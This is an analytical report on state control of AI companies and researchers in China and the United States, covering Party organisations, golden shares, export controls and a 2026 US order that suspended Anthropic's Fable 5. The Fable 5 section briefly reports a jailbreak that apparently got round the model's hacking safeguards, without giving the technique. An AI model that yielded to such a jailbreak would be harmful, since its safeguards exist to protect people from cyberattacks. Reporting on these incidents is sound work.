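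Benincasa asks why the flaws remain useful to the state if Chinese researchers still report them to the makers. Part of the reason may be that flaws often stay unpatched for months. VMware, an American software company, took nearly four months to patch flaws that researchers had shown at the 2021 Tianfu Cup, and many customers install patches late or never.

The United States has no equivalent duty. Private researchers report flaws voluntarily, usually for money or recognition, and the government has an internal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws it finds or buys. Benincasa argues that democracies would struggle to copy the Chinese system without damaging values such as transparency. He also warns that researchers may stop reporting flaws if they think the government will misuse them, though the available figures suggest this did not happen in China.

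### How far the precedent fits AI

The 2018 halt began much like the AI travel controls, with instructions to companies and no published order. In both cases officials could concentrate on a few people. A ministry doesn't need to watch the whole profession if one man can account for most of a company's reports to Microsoft.

However, software flaws are much easier to control than research skill. A researcher can write a flaw down and hand it in, and officials can record the date. Once officials have the flaw, they have little reason to keep the researcher at home, which may be why players could still go to DEFCON. An AI engineer can't hand in the ability to work out why a training run is failing. The engineer takes that ability to every conference, and it remains useful, whereas a flaw stops being useful once it is patched.

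Officials can also check compliance with rules on software flaws more easily than with rules on AI advice. Software makers publish the names of people who report flaws, so a ministry can compare those credits with its own records. There is no similar public record when an AI engineer gives advice to a foreign friend.

Security researchers gave up relatively little by obeying. They could no longer compete at Pwn2Own, but they could enter the Tianfu Cup and still collect rewards from Microsoft and Google. An AI engineer who can't leave China may lose a job abroad that pays far more than any bug report, and so has a stronger reason to look for a way around the rules.

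A finished model is the closest equivalent in AI to a software flaw. MOFCOM's temporary registration rule resembles the 48-hour rule because both make companies tell the state what they have without necessarily stopping them from sharing it. The record since 2018 suggests that China can enforce such a duty on large companies with fairly little effort. It offers much less evidence about whether China can stop engineers from sharing what they know.

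## Party and state inside private technology firms

Because China's controls on AI researchers work largely through employers, they depend on how much influence officials have over companies they neither own nor manage. The state and the Party have five main ways to influence a private company:

| Channel | Legal source | What officials can learn | What they can block or order |
|---|---|---|---|
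| Party organisation | Party constitution; Company Law | What members know about staff and plans | Nothing formally, in a private firm |
| Small state shareholding with special rights ("golden share") | The company's articles of association; a 2017 regulation on internet news | What a director sees | Whatever the articles allow, such as a veto over content |
| Duty to assist intelligence work | National Intelligence Law of 2017 | Data and technical details that an agency asks for | Help with an operation, and silence about it |
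| Licences and investigations | Securities, data and AI rules | Accounts, training data, how an algorithm works | A product launch, a listing or a sale |
| Summons to a meeting | Some data and cybersecurity laws; often no specific rule | Executives' explanations | Nothing formally, but the same officials may control licences |

### Party organisations

The Party constitution requires a workplace with at least three full Party members to form a Party organisation, and the Company Law requires the company to provide the conditions for its activities. In a state-owned company, the organisation discusses and decides major matters. In a private company, it is supposed to ensure that the firm follows the law and Party policy, lead the trade union and help the business develop. Neither text gives a private firm's Party organisation the power to veto a research project or dismiss an engineer.

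According to CNAS's *Against Atrophy* (2019), some joint ventures reported demands from 2015 onwards to write the Party organisation into their articles of association, and Party representatives in some foreign firms wanted a say in layoffs and promotions. A say in promotions could give these representatives influence over researchers, even if they never discussed the research.

The share of private businesses with a Party unit rose from 27 per cent in 2002 to 48 per cent in 2018, according to official business federation figures reported by Asia Times. Most of the rest had fewer than three Party members. The Party's own figure for 2017 was 73 per cent, or 1.88 million private firms. China then had about 27 million registered private companies, so that percentage must leave out most of the small ones. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, found that the Party had a much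 greater presence in large domestic companies than in small or foreign ones. Big AI developers such as Alibaba are therefore among the companies most likely to have a Party unit.

Several studies have tested whether Party organisations change what private firms do. Guo et al. (2024), in *Do private firms invest more in environmental protection under political control?*, used a nationwide survey and found that private firms with Party committees invested significantly more in environmental protection. The result held across different samples, measures and statistical methods. *Party branches, policy perception and corporate social responsibility* suggests that a branch influences a firm by making it more aware of government policy. Fang, using a sample of 759 from private firms in the Ningxia region, linked Party building to better business performance, partly through the firm's connections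 and partly through employees doing more than their jobs required.

But a firm that wants good relations with officials may both welcome a Party branch and spend more on pollution control, without one causing the other. The three-member rule helps researchers address this problem because they can compare firms just below the threshold with firms just above it, which should be much alike. *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance* (2022) used this method on a 2006 survey to study worker benefits and company performance.

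These studies concern pollution, welfare and profits, and don't test whether a Party organisation changes what a company researches or publishes. But they suggest that a Party organisation can pass government priorities on to managers, at least when following them costs the company little or brings rewards. Sixth Tone reports that family-run firms tend to view Party branches more negatively because a branch may weaken the family's control.

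### Golden shares

A golden share gives its holder rights that an investor with 1 per cent of a company would not normally have, such as a board seat or a veto. The term in Chinese rules is "special management share", and the 2017 regulation provides for such shares in internet news companies. The exact rights depend on each company's articles and its agreements with shareholders.

In 2021 an investment company partly owned by a fund of the Cyberspace Administration took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A similar stake in a subsidiary of Weibo, a social media company, came with a board seat and a veto over certain content decisions and future financing. A director can see a plan while the company is still discussing it, when a regulator might not hear of it until the company applies for permission.

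These stakes were in companies that distribute news and video. Among AI start-ups, the nearest known equivalent is at DeepSeek, which raised its first outside investment, $7.4 billion, in June 2026. China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China's AI IPO Rush* (2026) describes unusual terms, under which commercial investors got no voting rights and could not sell for five years, while the state-backed National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund got voting rights and no such lock-up.

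This was not necessarily a golden share, because voting rights are not a veto. The terms may even have helped DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, since private investors with $7 billion at stake would normally expect some votes. A second round in November brought in 31 new backers, including the state-owned phone company China Mobile (Dobler 2026, *DeepSeek holt 31 neue Geldgeber in die zweite Finanzierungsrunde*). A state-owned company may just want a good return or access to the technology, so its investment is weak evidence of political direction.

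### The duty to assist intelligence work

Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Anyone who obstructs them can be detained for up to 15 days. The Data Security Law gives the police and state security agencies a more routine way to obtain data, by requiring companies to cooperate when these agencies collect it for a criminal or national security case.

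Legal experts disagree about how far the intelligence duty extends. In a 2018 opinion for Huawei, the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law did not let agencies order a manufacturer to plant back doors in its equipment. Article 8 of the intelligence law also requires intelligence work to respect people's lawful rights. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that such limits mean little if a company can't enforce them against the government. Clarke seems right about a company that has received a demand, because it would have to challenge a security agency over a request it must keep secret.

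The law can't show how often agencies make such demands. In June 2025 a senior US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations and was sharing user information with the surveillance authorities (Taipei Times, 2025). The official spoke anonymously, for a government in a trade war with China. And if DeepSeek did help willingly, the case is weak evidence of what the law can force a reluctant company to do.

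### Licences, summonses and the Ant Group listing

Regulators can stop a company's business without having anyone inside the company. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. During an inspection, officials can ask where the training data came from, how the company labelled it and how the algorithm works. The rules exempt research that has not led to a public service, so under them officials learn much more about a chatbot than about the experiments behind the next model.

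A summons (*yuetan*) is a meeting at which officials tell executives what is wrong and what they expect. Caixin's morning news digest *T早报｜SpaceX披露每股定价135美元* (June 2026) reports that Beijing's market regulator had summoned five e-commerce platforms over excessive competition, and that three national departments had summoned seven ticketing platforms. Because a summons imposes no penalty, the company usually has nothing to challenge in court.

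The best-known summons came three days before Ant Group, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Ant had raised about $34 billion, and its stock market listing would have been the world's largest. On 24 October Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, publicly accused regulators of holding back innovation. On 2 November the central bank and three other agencies summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The same day, officials published draft rules requiring online lenders to provide at least 30 per cent of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Only about 2 per cent of the lending Ant arranged was on its own books.

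The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day, publicly citing the summons and the changing regulatory environment, and Ant announced that the Hong Kong listing was suspended too. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing Chinese officials, that Xi Jinping had personally made the decision. The timing suggests punishment for the speech, but regulators also had a serious concern about a lender that earned fees on loans while banks carried most of the risk, and they are unlikely to have drafted the lending rules from scratch in the nine days after the speech.

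In April 2021 Ant agreed to become a financial holding company under central bank supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than 50 per cent to about 6. That July, regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.1 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion), and Ant offered to buy back shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of its expected value in 2020.

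Officials did all this with rules, licences and fines. State investors, including the national social security fund, already owned Ant shares, but this had not stopped Ant from building a business that regulators disliked. The case is strong evidence that the government can overpower a private company once senior leaders decide to, but much weaker evidence that it directs such companies day to day.

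### Approval for American capital

The April 2026 instructions to refuse American capital unless it was cleared were given privately. Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* cites one source who named Moonshot AI as a recipient and another who named StepFun. Regulators had decided on a different restriction for ByteDance, which would need permission before approving sales of existing shares to American investors.

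Bloomberg's sources linked the instructions to Meta's purchase of Manus. The NDRC, MOFCOM and the three companies did not respond to requests for comment, and The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed the report.

Moonshot and StepFun had good reason to obey an unpublished instruction because both were considering listings in Hong Kong, which need approval from China's securities regulator. The regulator had become less willing to approve "red chips", companies incorporated abroad that do their business in China. StepFun was unwinding its overseas entities, which Bloomberg's sources said could take months and bring a large tax bill. Yang and Osawa reported in *Moonshot AI and Other Chinese Firms Weigh Corporate Overhaul* that Moonshot was considering a similar move. A company incorporated in China is easier for Chinese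 officials to supervise and harder to sell to a foreign buyer without their knowledge.

Officials left themselves room for exceptions. In June the regulator approved a Hong Kong listing by Momenta, a self-driving technology company incorporated offshore (Qi (2026), in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*). By September Moonshot was weighing a $5 billion listing there with Western banks among the arrangers, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*. The banks would sell the shares rather than keep them, but if American funds wanted to buy some, officials would have to decide whether the limit applied to those funds.

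It would be hard to measure how much investment the instructions prevented, because a US fund that did not invest in Moonshot may have been obeying the US government's own restrictions.

### User requests that reached Claude

On 10 September 2026 the American AI developer Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of using Claude's answers, without permission, to train their own models. More awkwardly for the Chinese government, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and showed customers Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them.

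Some of the customers worked for the Chinese state. One, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the military, had uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites. An engineer building a system for a large state-owned company had revealed internal code and working passwords. DeepSeek had forwarded requests from engineers building a case management system for a city's police.

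The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported later that month, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating both companies. According to Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026), regulators had summoned all seven and questioned staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, but had not decided on any penalty. Neither company had commented publicly, so the evidence for the inquiry comes from one news organisation's anonymous sources. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, but it had received the requests itself and could describe them in detail.

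The regulator focused on Moonshot and DeepSeek rather than Alibaba, even though Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, far more than to either of the others. Anthropic accused all three companies of copying Claude's abilities, but accused only Moonshot and DeepSeek of also exposing Chinese users' data. Officials seem to have cared more about data leaving China than about how Chinese companies had treated an American one.

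The episode also suggests that the state does not see everything inside these companies. Moonshot's campaign ran from May to July, and DeepSeek's took place in July, the month after the state fund got its voting rights. The regulator reportedly acted only after an American company published the details. Officials may have known earlier and kept quiet, but it is hard to see why they would have let police and military data keep flowing to the United States.

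### Rival agencies, local patrons and company experts

Government agencies want different things from AI companies. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules that would have made developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which hardly anyone could do for text collected from the internet. Six other agencies, including the NDRC and the science and industry ministries, joined it in issuing the final version that July. This version required only that developers take effective measures to improve the data, and added the exemption for research. The changes look like a compromise between an agency that polices content and others that want the industry to grow, though companies and academics had also criticised the draft.

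Officials also depend on companies for technical knowledge. FDD noted that MOFCOM consulted leading developers before proposing its export controls on AI models. When a ministry has to ask developers which models are dangerous, they can influence its judgment. They can't refuse the rules, but they can argue that a threshold would be unworkable or would help the Americans.

Local governments often protect their companies for the jobs, tax revenue and prestige. Shanghai shows how much a company can depend on this protection. Chen Jining, the city's Party chief, made AI central to its economic plans, and nearly every AI company there sought his support, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. On 24 November 2026 the anti-corruption authorities announced that they were investigating him. StepFun and Infinigence, which supplies computing power, soon suspended their plans to list in Hong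 Kong, according to Faisal's (2026) summary of the Reuters story, *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans*. The securities regulator began reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, although Reuters had not established any wrongdoing by the companies.

A local patron can therefore get a company money and introductions that a distant ministry would not provide, but the protection lasts only while the patron is in office. Other Shanghai technology firms carried on as before, and Reuters' sources expected some of the delays to ease once Chen had a successor.

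The Private Economy Promotion Law, in force since 20 May 2025, is meant to make companies less dependent on such relationships. It promises private firms equal treatment and forbids officials from seizing assets illegally or taking enforcement action against companies in other regions for profit. Local governments must also keep their lawful promises and contracts when officials change. StepFun might be able to rely on this rule if Shanghai withdrew a promised subsidy, but it could not use it to make the national securities regulator approve its listing.

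The law mainly targets local officials who try to get money out of companies. It leaves the national security powers of central ministries in place and calls on Party organisations in private firms to provide political guidance. It therefore protects an AI company better against an official who wants a bribe than against one who says its technology is too sensitive to leave China.

### Inside the AI laboratories

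There seems to be no detailed public account of what a Party organisation does inside a leading Chinese AI laboratory. DeepSeek almost certainly has the three Party members needed to form one, since membership is common among graduates of China's top universities. Such an organisation might review research plans, or it might mostly hold study sessions and collect dues.

Even with a list of a company's Party members, outsiders would find it difficult to tell whether a decision came from the Party or from management. In many private companies the Party secretary is also a senior manager, so even colleagues may not know which role that person was acting in.

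Some of the uncertainty about ownership may clear up soon. DeepSeek aims to list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027, according to China Money Network, and companies that sell shares to the public must describe their major shareholders and any special voting rights. A prospectus could show whether the state fund has a veto or a seat on DeepSeek's board, but it would not record phone calls between officials and the company.

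## The United States: passports, export controls and the June 2026 order on AI models

The US government can refuse a citizen a passport, although it has no equivalent of a Party organisation inside an AI laboratory. US citizens generally need a passport to leave the country legally, so a refusal can work much like an exit ban. The State Department refused passports to suspected Communists in the 1950s, and the lawsuits that followed still shape what the government may do to someone who wants to travel.

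### Passports and the Supreme Court

The painter Rockwell Kent wanted to visit England and attend a peace conference in Helsinki. The State Department believed he was a Communist, refused him a passport and told him to swear an affidavit about whether he had ever belonged to the party. He refused and sued. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for him by five votes to four, because Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports over people's beliefs or associations. The majority wrote that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away without due process of law, but left open how far Congress could restrict that right.

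The Court decided *Dayton v. Dulles* the same day. Weldon Bruce Dayton was a physicist with a research post waiting for him in Bombay. The State Department refused him a passport because of alleged links to people suspected of belonging to the Rosenberg spy ring, relying partly on confidential information that it would not show him. He won on the same ground as Kent. The case is the closest American precedent to the Chinese approval list because it involved a scientist, a job abroad and secret evidence.

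Congress had passed a ban on passports for Communists, but the Supreme Court struck it down too. Once an organisation was under a final order to register as Communist, the Subversive Activities Control Act of 1950 made it a crime for its members to apply for a passport or use one. The State Department revoked the passports of the historian Herbert Aptheker and of Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, who chaired the American Communist Party. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), six justices held the ban unconstitutional because it covered every member, however inactive, and every trip, whatever its purpose or destination, including one to read rare manuscripts in Oxford.

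The government won the next big case about an individual. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, had announced a campaign to expose CIA officers and drive them out of the countries where they worked. In 1979 the State Department revoked his passport under a regulation about people whose activities abroad were causing or likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), seven justices upheld the revocation. They treated freedom to travel abroad as weaker than freedom to travel within the United States, and held that a statement of reasons and a prompt hearing afterwards gave Agee enough protection. The government had hardly ever used the power, but the Court did not count that against it, because suitable occasions had been rare.

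The State Department still has that power. It also refuses passports to people who owe more than $2,500 in child support, and it can refuse or revoke passports over large tax debts. Appeals courts have upheld both measures.

Foreign citizens have less protection. From 1950 to 1955, immigration officials prevented Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, from returning to China. He later led China's missile programme. Regulations still let officials stop a foreign citizen from leaving if they believe that person is likely to disclose defence secrets, although the person can ask for a hearing.

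### Could an approval list survive in court?

If the Commerce Department required the founders and leading engineers of American laboratories to get permission for each trip abroad, a court would almost certainly strike the rule down. No statute authorises such a rule, and a lack of statutory authority was enough for Kent and Dayton to win. The rule would also be too broad, covering holidays as well as job interviews with rivals, which is the fault the Court found in the 1950 act. And if officials gave no reasons and offered no hearing, as seems to be the practice in China, the people affected would lack even the limited protection that Agee got.

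Congress could fix some of these faults. A law could require travel approval only for people who know specified secrets and only for specified countries, with written reasons for any refusal and a quick appeal. After *Agee*, such a law would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. The government already has a similar rule for its own employees with security clearances, who since 2017 have had to report private trips abroad and generally get approval for them. But they accept the rule when they take the clearance, and the usual penalty for ignoring it is losing the clearance, not being stopped at the airport. Extending the rule to private engineers who have never handled classified information would be a big step.

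Officials could instead try to use the *Agee* regulation against a single engineer. They would have to show that the engineer's plans abroad were likely to cause serious damage. They might be able to show this for someone leaving to build weapons for a hostile state, but it would be hard to show for someone leaving to give a talk.

### Rules on what people may share

American law therefore mostly restricts what travellers share, not whether they travel. The main instrument is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and which cover technical information as well as goods. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the rules treat the release as a "deemed export" to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

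Suppose Mei, a Chinese citizen, is on a work visa at an AI laboratory in San Francisco. The laboratory is helping to design a component for its data centres, using design technology that needs a licence for export to China. If a colleague shares his screen in a meeting and goes through the files with Mei and others, US rules treat this as an export to China, even though the files never leave the building.

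The laboratory should have applied for a licence before the meeting. BIS would have sent the application to the departments of State, Defense and Energy for review, and could have approved it with conditions, such as a list of files Mei may not open. If BIS refused, the laboratory would have to keep her off that part of the project. Her employer applies for the licence, not Mei, so she may know little about why it was refused. Wilful breaches can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

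Small changes in the facts would change the answer:

| Change in the facts | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Mei has a green card | No, because she no longer counts as a foreign person |
| The design is already public | No |
| Mei works at a university, and her team is free to publish its results and intends to | Normally no |
| Mei flies to Shanghai on holiday without the files | No |
| Mei explains the design to a friend there | Yes, as an ordinary export |

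The university row reflects the exclusion for fundamental research, which covers research in science, engineering and mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared, provided the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A university group that publishes everything can usually let foreign students see all its work. The exclusion doesn't cover methods that a company keeps secret, so the rules can restrict an AI laboratory's most valuable knowledge.

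In practice, US export controls restrict little AI research, because the Commerce Department has not put general methods for training AI on its control list. The Biden administration added the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. An engineer like Mei can probably read her laboratory's training code without a licence.

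In October 2022 Commerce also issued chip rules that required "US persons" to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at factories in China, even if the equipment they worked on had no American parts. The term covers citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, so an American repairing a Dutch machine in Wuhan needed a licence to continue.

The Dutch toolmaker ASML immediately told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from the memory-chip maker YMTC. Commerce had published the rule, the penalties were severe, and a few large employers could apply it to all their affected staff at once. But the rule did not bind people who gave up their US citizenship. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, had been a US citizen for years but later appeared in the company's filings as Chinese. In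 2023 Commerce exempted people working for companies based in the United States or close allies.

No equivalent rule covers AI research in general. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that Americans may need a licence to help train models that they know will serve Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These rules mostly do not apply to an American who takes an ordinary research job at a Chinese AI company and brings no controlled technology.

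### The letter of 12 June

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied these regulations to AI models themselves. Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions* that the United States now has a licensing system for advanced models in all but name, and makes the case at greater length in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The official policy was the opposite. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. It stated that nothing in that section authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

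The following week Anthropic released Fable 5, a less powerful version of its Mythos 5 model with stronger safeguards against use in hacking. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

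This was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce doesn't have to consult the public or publish the letter. Commerce had used such letters mainly for chips and chipmaking equipment, and HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Nvidia received one in 2025 about products for China. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

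The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, says the company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company said it would obey the order but disagreed with it. It argued that if officials recalled every company's products over narrow jailbreaks, nearly all new releases would stop.

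Officials explained the controls through the press. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown a jailbreak that made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes another official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

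It's difficult to judge between these accounts without the test results. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed with Anthropic on the main factual point, writing in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem. The government also had reasons to be unfriendly, since the Pentagon had been fighting the company in court for months after labelling it a "supply chain risk".

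The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

### How the controls ended

Two weeks later, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. According to Tech Policy Press, this second letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls altogether, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

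In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to Cyber Security News (2026), which cites the letter of 30 June. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. The promise about future models goes well beyond the jailbreak, and a company is much more likely to agree to such terms when its main product is switched off.

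Without having received a letter, OpenAI announced on 26 June that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plans at the government's request. OpenAI also said it did not think this process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

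Conner reads OpenAI's decision as a response to what had happened to Anthropic. The dates fit, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, came close to confirming it in July. A congressman asked him whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models from developers that skipped the executive order's voluntary route, and that the industry now knew this, S&P Global (2026) reported. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its business with the government. But Chinese officials who ask a company to keep an engineer at home also rely on the company knowing what else they could do.

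### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by the start of August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described its contents based on accounts from people briefed at the White House. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open models and seems likely to exclude many companies with weaker systems.

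One provision affects researchers directly. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. These limits, which would apply to American staff too, resemble ordinary security precautions and don't restrict what employees do outside work. But they could delay an engineer who needs the model to finish an experiment by a month.

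Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that has often opposed Trump, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, for material that other laws protect and for internal government communications. Parts of the framework may well be properly secret, since the executive order classifies the tests of models' hacking abilities. The exemption for internal communications is harder to justify if the July document is the version officials showed to companies.

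The term "licensing system" describes the position of a few companies fairly well. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would be taking a serious risk if they released a much stronger closed model without asking the US government first. The term doesn't fit the rest of the industry, and the executive order doesn't punish developers for staying out. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have made such a system mandatory without authority from Congress. A voluntary framework backed by the threat of a private letter avoids that problem, at least until a court examines the letter.

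### The June order and the five questions

Lutnick made the decision within his own department. Kessler told Congress that "is informed" letters don't require the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications normally need. He said that a testing centre elsewhere in Commerce had assessed the risk. He also said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive, but would neither confirm nor deny that there had been one.

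The legal basis was weak. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but the letter restricted nationals of every country and named no such use. It also cited a law allowing temporary controls on emerging technology. In a separate letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed that law's consultation process.

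It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce's best reply is that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy. Rozenshtein still finds the legal framework "facially plausible", and it is strongest when applied to employees who can open the weights.

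Washington's order affected Anthropic's staff as well as its product. It expressly named the company's foreign employees and kept them from using its best models for about two weeks. They may have included some of the people who would have fixed the jailbreak. None of them needed permission to travel, publish or change jobs, but a longer ban would have made it very difficult for a laboratory to employ foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that losing them would weaken America's lead in AI.

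Anthropic received a letter, which the fictional Lin in Hangzhou would not. But the letter gave no facts to dispute, so Anthropic had little basis for an appeal. An appeal within Commerce would normally go to the head of BIS, who reports to Lutnick. The export control law also exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used the models, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so there was little left for the judge to cancel.

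The order was enforced very effectively. While a one-sentence order from the NDRC took months to separate Manus from Meta, Lutnick's letter removed two models worldwide within hours because both ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Commerce could not have withdrawn an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

There is much less evidence that the order made anyone safer. If other public models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic and the open letter's signatories said, foreign hackers lost little. American defenders also lost access to the models. The order most clearly affected AI companies' behaviour. One promised to coordinate its future releases with the government, and another delayed a launch when asked.

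The main contrast with China is that people could challenge the controls publicly afterwards. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the government on the evening the letter arrived, Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Kessler had to answer hostile questions from Congress in July. Alibaba and DeepSeek have said nothing about the travel rules for their staff. Even so, neither Congress nor a court ended the US controls. Anthropic negotiated its release from them, and the government still has the power that Lutnick used.

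## Stopping publication in democracies: the H-bomb article, secret patents and bird flu

The June 2026 order cut off access to a product. Democracies have also tried to stop people from publishing what they know, which is harder because the law protects speech more strongly than access to products. They have tried this with an American magazine, thousands of inventors and a Dutch virologist, using a different legal power in each case.

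### The article on the hydrogen bomb

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats all data on the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons as "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified them. The restriction applies automatically, whatever the data's source, so even people who have never worked for the government can produce Restricted Data by working something out themselves. Lawyers call such knowledge "born secret". Disclosing it is a crime if the person has reason to believe the disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign country, and the government can ask a court to block it in advance.

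In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The editor wanted to show that official secrecy was oppressive and ineffective. The government found out when the managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check the technical facts. Officials replied within days that publication would break the law and offered to help rewrite the secret parts, but the magazine refused. The government sued on 8 March and got a temporary order against publication the next day, according to the opinion of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

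American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the government proves otherwise. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court allowed for a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop The New York Times and The Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of decisions on the Vietnam War, and lost by six votes to three. Under the usual test, which comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people.

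Judge Robert Warren held that Morland's article met this test, but some of his findings fit it badly. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building the weapon takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He thought it "could possibly" help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. That would be terrible, but it would take years and depend on many decisions by a foreign government, so it is hard to call the harm "immediate".

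Warren seems to have been persuaded mainly by what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could put that right, whereas nobody could undo a nuclear war that the article might contribute to if he wrongly allowed it.

The magazine also argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren disagreed, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, who testified in writing that some of the concepts were unknown outside the weapons programme. Warren added that it takes skill to pick the relevant facts out of scattered public sources. To show how long a simple idea can stay hidden, he cited a French team in the 1930s that made an elementary oversight, which other nuclear physicists took about a year to notice.

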